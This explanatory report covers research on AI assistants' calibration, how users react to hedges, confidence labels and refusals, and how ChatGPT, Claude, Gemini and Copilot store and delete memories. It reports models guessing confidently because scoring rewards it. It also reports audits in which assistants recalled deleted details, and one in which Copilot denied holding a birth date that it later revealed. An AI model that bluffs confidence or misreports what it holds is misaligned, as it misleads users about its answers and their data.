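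ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some deliberately odd, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, so a company that switches to a smaller model to save money may also make its confidence signal less reliable.

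### Whether the words match the confidence

Most users see words and not numbers. Tao and colleagues had people rate how confident various hedged sentences sounded, trained a small program to imitate the ratings, and used it to score models' answers. These are the results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Signal | GPT-5: ECE | GPT-5: AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4: ECE | Claude Sonnet 4: AUROC |
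|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Wording when told to hedge if unsure | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| A number on request | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but the confidence numbers it gave on request did. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were no help, though its wording became informative when it was instructed to hedge. Both models could distinguish their better answers from their worse ones to some degree, but neither showed this well by default. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge raised its ranking score from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA.

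These tests compare wording with the truth. A model might instead use "perhaps" in an unusual but consistent way, which users or software could learn to interpret. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how rarely its other answers to the same question contradicted that sentence. They then averaged this confidence for each hedging phrase the model used and checked whether the average held for new questions.

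The meaning of a model's confidence phrases held fairly steady within a dataset and less so across datasets. For GPT-5, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across them, so a phrase that meant "fairly sure" on one subject could mean something quite different on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were lower, at 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence, which makes them predictable but uninformative.

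The order of the phrases was more stable across datasets, but largely because it included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the correlation between datasets, where 1 means the same order every time, fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For most models, then, the useful information is whether the model hedges at all, and the difference between "probably" and "I think" means little. Even a perfect match would show only that the words reflect how consistent the model is, so they would not reveal a mistake it always makes.

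### Why guessing pays

Some errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the text, as it can with spelling. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

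Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version in *Nature*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks. Only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

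Two OpenAI models show how ranking by accuracy alone distorts comparisons. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. When researchers told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower the first time only because it declined to answer so many questions.

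Training can create the same incentive. Damani and colleagues point out that reasoning models usually earn a reward for a correct answer even if it was a guess. Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

### Rewarding honest doubt

One remedy is to make the model state its confidence during training and to penalise it for being far off. Damani and colleagues used this reward, where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence:

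reward = c − (q − c)²

A squared-error penalty on stated confidence can train a model to report how sure it should be. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.36 for stating 95% and 0.24 for stating 60%. Stating the true chance always gives the lowest average penalty, so the model no longer gains by overstating its confidence. On HotpotQA, a small model trained with this penalty had an expected calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On unfamiliar datasets the improvement was smaller, from 0.46 to 0.21.

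Better calibration does not guarantee a better ranking. Wang and colleagues applied the same reward to another small model and found that its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few frequently used confidence values. Training can reward only the values a model produces, so a model that almost never states 40% has little chance to learn when 40% is right. Training the model first on examples that covered the whole range of confidence improved both measures with all five reward methods the team tested.

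The other remedy is to change the tests. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%.

Researchers tested stated penalties for wrong answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, which would give a developer a reason not to use it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four models scored below zero even though they were told the penalty,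 so they would have done better by declining every question.

In everyday use, people rarely say how bad a wrong answer would be. The woman asking about ibuprofen does not say how sure the assistant must be before it answers, so the assistant has to judge that a wrong answer could harm her far more than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

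## What do people do when an assistant says it is unsure?

People trust an answer less when the assistant says it is unsure, and some of them check it. Whether they then reach a better answer depends on whether they have another source to consult and how often the answers it is unsure about are wrong. People also interpret the same confidence signal in different ways.

### Two early experiments

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search assistant that was right half the time, and a fourth group had no assistant. Everyone could search the web. In two of the three assistant groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

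First-person hedges had clearer effects than impersonal ones. People who saw them agreed with the assistant on 74.8% of questions and gave the right final answer on 72.8%. In the group that saw no hedges, those figures were 80.9% and 63.9%. Impersonal hedges moved both figures in the same direction, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. First-person hedges also seemed to make people check more. They reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. They were less willing to use the system in future, although their opinion of its competence and honesty hardly changed.

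The people with no assistant scored 74.2%, at least as high as any other group, because they searched the web for nearly every question. This result is weak evidence about current assistants, which are right far more than half the time.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that answers from three older models were right. When one answer was right and another wrong, a model's internal probabilities favoured the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations gave the right one a higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

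The team then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate an assistant whose words match its confidence, they kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

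Web access may explain why accuracy rose in one experiment but not the other, since people who learn that an answer is doubtful can only guess if they have no better source. Participants in the medical experiment could look things up, while Steyvers and colleagues told theirs to use what they knew and what the model had written.

### What "85% confident" means to people

Greta Warren of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues, most of them then at Meta, ran three studies of confidence signals and source displays. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), they begin with interviews of eight Americans aged 16 to 29, who looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they did not agree on what that meant. Several changed their interpretation in the course of the interview. Applied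 to the ibuprofen answer, their readings of "85% confident" would lead to quite different conclusions:

| What "85% confident" might mean | What the woman with the sore back would conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that the advice is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | Most of the advice is right, but some part of it is wrong |
| The share of the answer that comes from the cited source | Most of this is on the NHS page |
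| The agreement among sources | Most reputable pages give the same advice |
| The assistant has already checked | There is no need to check |

The last reading is the most dangerous. One interviewee said that if the chatbot was very confident, it must have double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. But the usual ways of producing a confidence score don't involve checking a source. Warren and colleagues suggest telling users what the score represents and how it is calculated.

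Most interviewees preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact, but others found percentages vague.

A survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly found a similar gap between wanting a confidence signal and using it. For health advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident, compared with 42% for games and role-play. But asking a chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer, well behind searching online or reviewing the sources. About 96% said they checked answers at least some of the time, but the true share may be lower, given how few links people open when researchers count them.

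### A large experiment with small effects

In the third study, 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was correct in half of the conditions and incorrect in the other half. The incorrect labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

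People saw the answer in one of six forms: with nothing added, with a "high" or "low" confidence label, with the same label in a more prominent bubble, with a percentage (85% or 30%), with source icons, or with source icons and a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. They rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot. The researchers then told them whether the answer was correct and asked about their trust again.

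Among people who saw some kind of confidence signal, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. These ratings do not show how either signal would compare with no signal. The signal was unrelated to whether the answer was correct, but it affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, with correct answers scoring 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63 across the whole experiment.

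The form of the signal mattered even less. No two forms differed reliably in how accurate people thought the answer was. Initial trust was highest with plain confidence labels and lowest with percentages, even though the interviewees preferred percentages.

Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the differences in trust between the six forms disappeared, as one would expect, since a confidence signal is of little use to someone who already knows the result. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. In ordinary use, though, people often learn whether an answer was right too late or not at all, so they may act on their first impression.

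Trust also fell further on average after a high-confidence signal than after a low-confidence one (0.57 points compared with 0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious signals may be safer, but some of the difference may be because people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose.

The experiment can't show what effect a well-calibrated signal would have. Right and wrong answers alike were shown with high and low confidence, so someone who followed the signal could do no better than someone who ignored it. Each person saw only one answer and had no chance to learn whether the signal was reliable. Participants didn't have to make a decision and couldn't click on anything, which gave them little reason to look closely. The researchers also suggest that the signals had less influence on medical answers, but in their test the effect of confidence level on perceived accuracy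 did not differ significantly between topics.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a much larger effect when people chose whether to rely on a short phrase. Only 4% relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", while 96% relied on one that began "I am certain it's". Phrases that seem similar also produced different results, with 52% relying on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's". These were bare templates in a trivia task, so people had little else to judge by. A full chatbot answer also gives them reasons, detail and a fluent style, all of which compete with the hedge.

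### Marking the doubtful parts

One interviewee proposed that the chatbot mark the parts of its answer that need checking. This should help in principle, because a single score for a long answer does not show where the problem is.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with an assistant's answers, four of which were right. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A fourth saw individual words shaded red according to how low a probability the model gave them.

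People who saw the shaded words agreed with the assistant more than those who saw no sign of doubt. The diagram did not increase agreement, but people who saw it did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided. Both the diagram and the single score made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three reliably improved accuracy.

The software calculated and displayed each kind of score differently, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. Word probabilities are also a poor guide to errors, because they depend partly on wording. Still, shading a few words red could plausibly backfire by making the rest look approved. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked the text without highlights. Methods that compare repeated answers are weakest in that text, because they don't highlight a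 mistake that the model makes every time.

U-Lens is a tool that lists the claims in a long answer that most need checking, explains how each might be wrong, and suggests a way to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the tool with simple low, medium and high labels on each sentence. Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 used both, and could make up to five checks per answer.

With U-Lens, participants finished in 22 minutes on average, compared with 29 with the labels. They used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on claims that were correct, compared with 1.75. They correctly judged 72.5% of the claims they checked, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but this difference could be chance in such a small group. So even when nearly every claim they checked contained an error, people often failed to reach the right verdict.

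Several participants worried about what U-Lens failed to mark. One said of an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another felt obliged to search the rest of the text for problems the tool had missed, which used up some of the time it had saved.

### Declining to answer

An assistant that is very unsure can decline to answer, which at least prevents people from accepting a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. The responses included right answers, wrong answers and, for most groups, two or four refusals.

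People were more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. When the assistant refused twice, giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four refusals, giving a reason made no clear difference. People did not rate the assistant's other answers as more accurate when it refused some questions.

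The participants were rating answers they did not need. The study did not measure whether people who got a refusal later found the right answer elsewhere, which matters more to the woman with the sore back than her satisfaction does. Still, the results give a company that judges its product by user ratings a reason to let the assistant guess.

Refusals also remove right answers that a hedge would leave for the user to judge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model has to discard more than half of its right answers, because its ability to tell them from its wrong ones is limited. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong answers to at most about 37 right and 2 wrong, and leave some 60 questions unanswered.

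### Asking a question first

Sometimes the assistant is unsure because it lacks a fact that the user could supply. In the ibuprofen case, it could ask which blood pressure tablets the woman takes. Asking removes a cause of error that highlights and percentages cannot remove, but it also affects how people treat the answer that follows.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each decision came with fixed requirements, and the assistant's prepared answer sometimes broke one of them. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. In the smart lock task, for example, it asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. The faulty answer matched their choice but proposed a two-week delivery, although the lock had to be in place within a week.

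| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but did not report more trust in the assistant. The answers they received also suited them better, which partly explains why they accepted more of them. Better fit does not easily explain why they accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, but 43% when it was elsewhere. They were also less likely to point out the fault when they had been asked about that part.

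The researchers planted the same faults whether or not the assistant had asked a question, but in real use a good question should prevent some errors. The last row of the table shows that people accepted faulty answers a third more often after questions, so the assistant would have to make at least a quarter fewer errors (1 − 39 ÷ 52) to keep the number of accepted faulty answers from rising. A question about the tablets might well prevent that many errors, but one about whether the woman prefers pills or gel probably would not.

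### When doubt makes people reject right answers

A hedge can push people away from good advice as well as bad. Because the hedges in the 2024 medical experiment appeared at random, Kim and colleagues could compare what people did with and without them, separately for right and wrong answers:

| | Right answers accepted: no hedge | Right answers accepted: hedge | Wrong answers rejected: no hedge | Wrong answers rejected: hedge |
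|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The impersonal hedge cost nearly 12 percentage points on right answers, and the first-person hedge only 3. Both did more good than harm, but the assistant was wrong half the time. To see when a hedge would help in general, let G be the rise in wrong answers rejected, L the fall in right answers accepted, and p the share of hedged answers that are right:

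net gain = (1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive only when p is below G ÷ (G + L). With the figures above, the first-person hedge would improve decisions if fewer than about 74% of the hedged answers were right, and the impersonal one if fewer than about 57% were. The estimates behind these thresholds are rough, but if an assistant is right 95% of the time, putting "I'm not sure, but" in front of everything would clearly make its users reject more right answers than wrong ones. It has to hedge only the doubtful answers, and it needs good calibration to identify them.

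Highlighting can have the same drawback. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which marking the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but led people to reject correct answers more often.

The formula treats both mistakes as equally harmful, but for the woman with the sore back they are not. If she follows the advice to wait when it is wrong, she has a few more days of pain. If the assistant's "I'm not certain" persuades her to ignore the advice when it is right, she may damage her kidneys. However the assistant words its doubt about her tablets, it should make clear that she needs to call her doctor first.

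## What do assistants remember about users, and can users see and delete all of it?

An assistant that asks the woman with the sore back which tablets she takes can keep her answer for later chats. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all keep details like this from ordinary chats, usually without being asked. Users can view and delete some of these details. But in a 2026 audit, three of five assistants could recall far more than they displayed. Two of those three still answered about a quarter of direct personal questions correctly after the auditors had deleted the chats and saved memories.

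### How a remark in one chat reaches another

To remember a user, the software stores something about them, usually as text in a database. When the user later sends a message, the software retrieves stored text that seems relevant and adds it to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, which may or may not use that text. This process doesn't change the model's weights. Separately, OpenAI may train its models on chats and remembered details from personal accounts, unless the user turns that setting off.

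OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes two changes to how ChatGPT stores information about users. The original version, from April 2024, wrote short notes called saved memories during a chat and depended on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". These notes went out of date. A user who had returned home from the trip and asked which takeaways were still open might get a list of places in Singapore.

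In April 2025, the company added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that goes through past chats and picks out details without being prompted. At first, it worked alongside saved memories. The June 2026 system relies on a stronger version that also updates its notes over time, so a trip to Singapore first noted as planned is later noted as past. Some users can still switch back to the older list of saved memories.

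Replacing a list of one-sentence saved memories with a synthesised profile makes memory more current but harder to inspect. Each line in the profile may draw on many chats, and the system may reword it from one week to the next. If a user deletes a line, the chats it came from remain.

In both versions, ChatGPT looks for stored context only when it is likely to improve a response, according to OpenAI. OpenAI sets no separate limit on how much ChatGPT can draw from past chats.

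### What ChatGPT shows its users

The memory summary is a page of highlights from the profile. OpenAI warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. The company does not explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive details count as unsuitable, the page would leave out some of what users most want to check.

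OpenAI began listing memory sources under ChatGPT's answers in May 2026, shortly before it introduced the new memory system. This list may also be incomplete, but OpenAI promised to make it more comprehensive over time, VentureBeat reported. Businesses often keep their own logs of what their software retrieved. VentureBeat pointed out that ChatGPT's list is separate from those logs, so the two may differ on what went into an answer.

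Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. This is convenient, but the model writes this text too, and it can also leave things out. In the audit described below, ChatGPT's reply to a general question revealed less than its settings page did.

### Hiding a memory and deleting it

ChatGPT may offer the option "Don't mention this again" next to an item in the summary. OpenAI explains that this only reduces future references to the information, although the label sounds like deletion. The original chat, file or email stays where it was.

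Turning off memory in ChatGPT doesn't delete past chats, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory on again later. The "Delete and turn off memory" option removes the remembered information in the summary but not the past chats. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

Suppose the woman's doctor has ruled out kidney disease and she wants every trace of the old diagnosis gone. She would have to look in all of these places:

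- the memory summary
- the list of saved memories
- her chats, including archived ones
- files in her ChatGPT library, such as a hospital letter
- connected apps, such as her email

Deleting a saved memory in ChatGPT doesn't delete the chat it came from, and the memory may remain if a user deletes only the chat. If she disconnects her email, ChatGPT can no longer read it, but the chats that already used it remain. Deletion can also take time, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. If the stored data includes a wrong diagnosis, she might do better to correct it with a single message to ChatGPT, though this does not remove the record.

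Keeping something out of ChatGPT's memory is easier than removing it later. A temporary chat doesn't create or update memories, and before starting one the user can choose whether it may use existing memories. This only helps people who know beforehand that they don't want what they are about to write saved to memory.

### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

The other large assistants offer similar controls but differ in what they keep. According to *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), all four have memory on by default for ordinary personal accounts.

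| Assistant | What it keeps | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories or a synthesised profile; it can also draw on chats, files and connected apps | Summary, list of saved memories, sources under answers |
| Claude | Short files, one for each topic | Read, edit or delete any topic; pause or reset all memory |
| Gemini | Details from past chats, and information the user adds | Delete chats, turn off the use of past chats, ask for an answer without personalisation |
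| Copilot | Key details such as name, interests and goals | Edit or delete memories, turn off personalisation |

Claude is the most cautious assistant about sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude doesn't store information about subjects such as health, race, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting for them. Once the setting is on, a notice appears each time Claude saves such information. Claude never saves certain facts, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks. With the default settings, Claude should not have saved the woman's kidney disease. That protects her privacy, but Claude might then answer a question about ibuprofen without accounting for the disease, which is the most important fact.

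Deleting memories from Claude has become slightly more work. The earlier version of memory, which reached all users in March 2026 according to Syracuse University, kept a running summary. When a user deleted a chat, its contents were removed from the summary within a day. The current version saves topics during the chat, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* warns that deleting a chat no longer removes the memories that came from it, so the user has to delete both. However, a list of topics is easier to read and correct than a summary. Memory is off by default on Claude's Team and Enterprise plans.

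Google turns on Gemini's use of past chats by default. Users can switch off personalisation for a single chat, but Google warns that Gemini can still save that chat and use it to personalise answers elsewhere. To avoid this, they need a temporary chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a separate place where Gemini keeps information that users add themselves. Google says it deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default.

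Microsoft tells users that Copilot doesn't remember demographic or other sensitive data, but the audit below puts that in doubt. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product, is supposed to save a detail only when the user clearly intends it to. In Microsoft's example, it would remember "I prefer Python for all data science tasks" but not a request to write some Python code. In that product, too, deleting a chat leaves the saved memories in place, and Microsoft says that switching memory off stops Copilot from using them but does not delete them.

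### What ChatGPT chose to save

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used real ChatGPT histories to study what ends up in memory. The histories were obtained through the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of their data. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, requested their histories and donated them. The histories of 65 users contained saved memories, 2,050 in all. ChatGPT saved each memory by calling a tool that left a record, so the team could trace every memory back to the message that triggered it.

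Of the messages, 84 (4%) contained a request such as "remember", "note that" or "forget". ChatGPT created the other 96% of memories without being asked. Searching for such words would miss requests in unusual wording, and perhaps some in other languages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) allowed for both problems by searching for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and accepting near matches to catch misspellings. It found a similar share in donated histories from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where over 95% of the memories were created without a request.

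Most of a user's saved memories are therefore things they never decided to save, so they have little reason to check them. They may not object to these memories, though. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for recipes may be glad not to repeat it. The next section discusses whether an assistant should ask before saving a memory.

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o classify the memories, and it labeled 28% as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it and 52% as containing psychological information. The psychological category is broad and covers any mention of what a person wants, plans, feels, believes or knows. Nearly three quarters of these psychological memories recorded a desire, which could be as ordinary as a preference or a goal. Others were much more intimate, such as one noting that the user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family, and another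 recording a fear of failure in career decisions.

ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of participants. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save such sensitive details unless the user explicitly asked. The classifier's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the classifier would have to be wrong very often for ChatGPT to have followed the policy.

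The paper also reports GPT-4o's judgments of whether each memory followed from the user's history. GPT-4o rated 77% as directly stated or fairly paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". Some of the memories that looked unsupported came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. These ratings are more informative than the paper's claim that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users said, which overstates the result. The 84% is the average share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history, including earlier memories, so a false statement can score well if it uses words from that history.

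A wrong guess about health can do more harm than one about music. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting records of diagnoses. If the woman once asked whether back pain could come from her kidneys, a memory that she has kidney disease would be this kind of mistake, and it would make the assistant's later advice about ibuprofen look better founded than it was.

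Both teams studied memories that ChatGPT saved one at a time. Their data can't show what the background process adds, because a synthesised profile doesn't leave the same record in a user's history.

### Testing with invented users

Outsiders without access to a company's database can test what an assistant remembers by telling it invented facts and checking which ones it later repeats. Jarin and colleagues did this in June and July 2026 with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot. They invented two users with 83 attributes each, from a home address to a medical condition, and chose unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to answer correctly from general knowledge. The full audit took about 3,800 sessions.

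The figures below come from accounts with ordinary chats, where invented users mentioned these facts while getting help with everyday tasks and never told the assistant to remember anything. The team deleted the chats, kept the saved memories, and looked for the attributes in three ways: they read the settings page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute by name. The last column adds the visible share to the gap that the paper reports.

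| Assistant | Visible on the settings page | Revealed by a general question | Revealed by specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the settings page did. The gap was over 30 points for ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, and zero for Claude. Even Claude's page omitted five attributes that the questions revealed. The page showed 21 of the 83 attributes, while the page and the questions together revealed 26.

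People who want to know what an assistant has stored about them will probably start with the general question, but with ChatGPT that question revealed less than half as much as the specific ones. With Claude, the page was a much better guide than the general question. Specific questions work best, but users have to know what to ask about, and they are least likely to ask about something they have forgotten mentioning.

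Even a specific question can get a misleading reply. When the auditors asked Copilot for the user's birth date, it said it didn't have it, but it gave the date in response to a different kind of prompt. The disclosure is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's assurance that Copilot doesn't remember demographic data.

Jarin and colleagues conclude that the assistants keep memories that users can't see. In ChatGPT's case, this fits OpenAI's warning about the summary. But the team had only recently deleted the chats, and if the deletion was still in progress, some answers may have come from the old chats rather than a hidden profile. An assistant could also guess a few of the attributes, such as gender, without remembering anything. Neither possibility seems likely to explain a 30-point gap.

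### After deletion

Next, the auditors also deleted the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute again. The table shows how often the assistants answered a direct question correctly before and after this deletion. These rates are lower than those in the previous table, where an attribute counted if it came out even once in repeated attempts. Replika's first figure is calculated from the average for all five.

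| Assistant | Chats deleted, saved memories kept | Everything deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and Gemini, though Gemini still revealed 2.9% of the attributes in response to indirect requests. Deletion made hardly any difference for Copilot. After deletion, ChatGPT still revealed details that nobody could guess, including a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis, a work visa approval, and a user's estrangement from their parents.

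The team waited 48 hours to allow for delays, but whether that was long enough depends on the product. Anthropic promised to update Claude's earlier summary within 24 hours, so two days should have been enough. When a user turns off the use of chat history, for example, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, so some of what ChatGPT revealed might have disappeared by the end of that period.

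Gemini's result also suggests that time matters. The auditors' accounts had no option to delete its saved memories, so they could only follow the chat deletion instructions again. Gemini's rate still fell from 10.3% to zero, perhaps because Google's systems had finished deleting the data by then.

The ChatGPT result has another possible explanation. The auditors pressed "delete all" for chats and saved memories, but they don't mention clearing the memory summary, which OpenAI lists as a separate place to delete data. OpenAI was extending its new system to free accounts during those weeks. If the test accounts had it, a synthesised profile may have remained after both deletions.

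The audit shows what would happen to a reasonably careful user who presses both buttons and checks two days later, but it doesn't prove that ChatGPT keeps deleted information for good. A retest after 30 days, using every deletion step that the makers list, would settle much of the doubt. The results also come from only two invented users, and at least one product has changed since. The auditors deleted Claude's memories through a "manage memory" window that belongs to its earlier version, so Claude's good result may not apply to the current one.

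### Asking the assistant to show, change or erase a memory

Many people will never open a settings page and will just tell the assistant to forget something. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works with five memory systems that developers can attach to a model. GPT-5.6 Luna ran the conversations for all five. The systems are research and developer tools, so the scores don't apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude.

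In the viewing test, a user asked what the memory held on a topic. To get a full score, the assistant had to report every relevant item, its source and whether it was still current, without inventing anything. In the erasing test, the user asked the assistant to delete a fact. This counted as successful only if the assistant could state the fact before the request and no longer revealed it afterwards. In the editing test, which was stricter, the user changed one fact and the assistant had to answer questions about other facts that depended on it, giving only the new answer. For example, someone who moves to another city also has a different nearest airport.

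| Memory system | Viewing score | Successful erasures | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent text only | 84.00% | 0.00% | 0.61% |
| MilaMem | 82.58% | 47.00% | 3.05% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 81.61% | 0.00% | 3.66% |
| Mem0 | 80.66% | 0.00% | 2.44% |
| Letta | 65.90% | 19.00% | 3.66% |

The zeros for erasure are due as much to the test's set-up as to the systems. HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only if the request contains its exact text, and Mem0 can delete records by number, but the test did not connect that function. MilaMem's result is more telling because the team built this prototype themselves and equipped it to interpret requests to forget, yet it still failed more than half the time. When it succeeds, it hides the memory from future searches but leaves the text in a log, much as "Don't mention this again" leaves the original chat in place.

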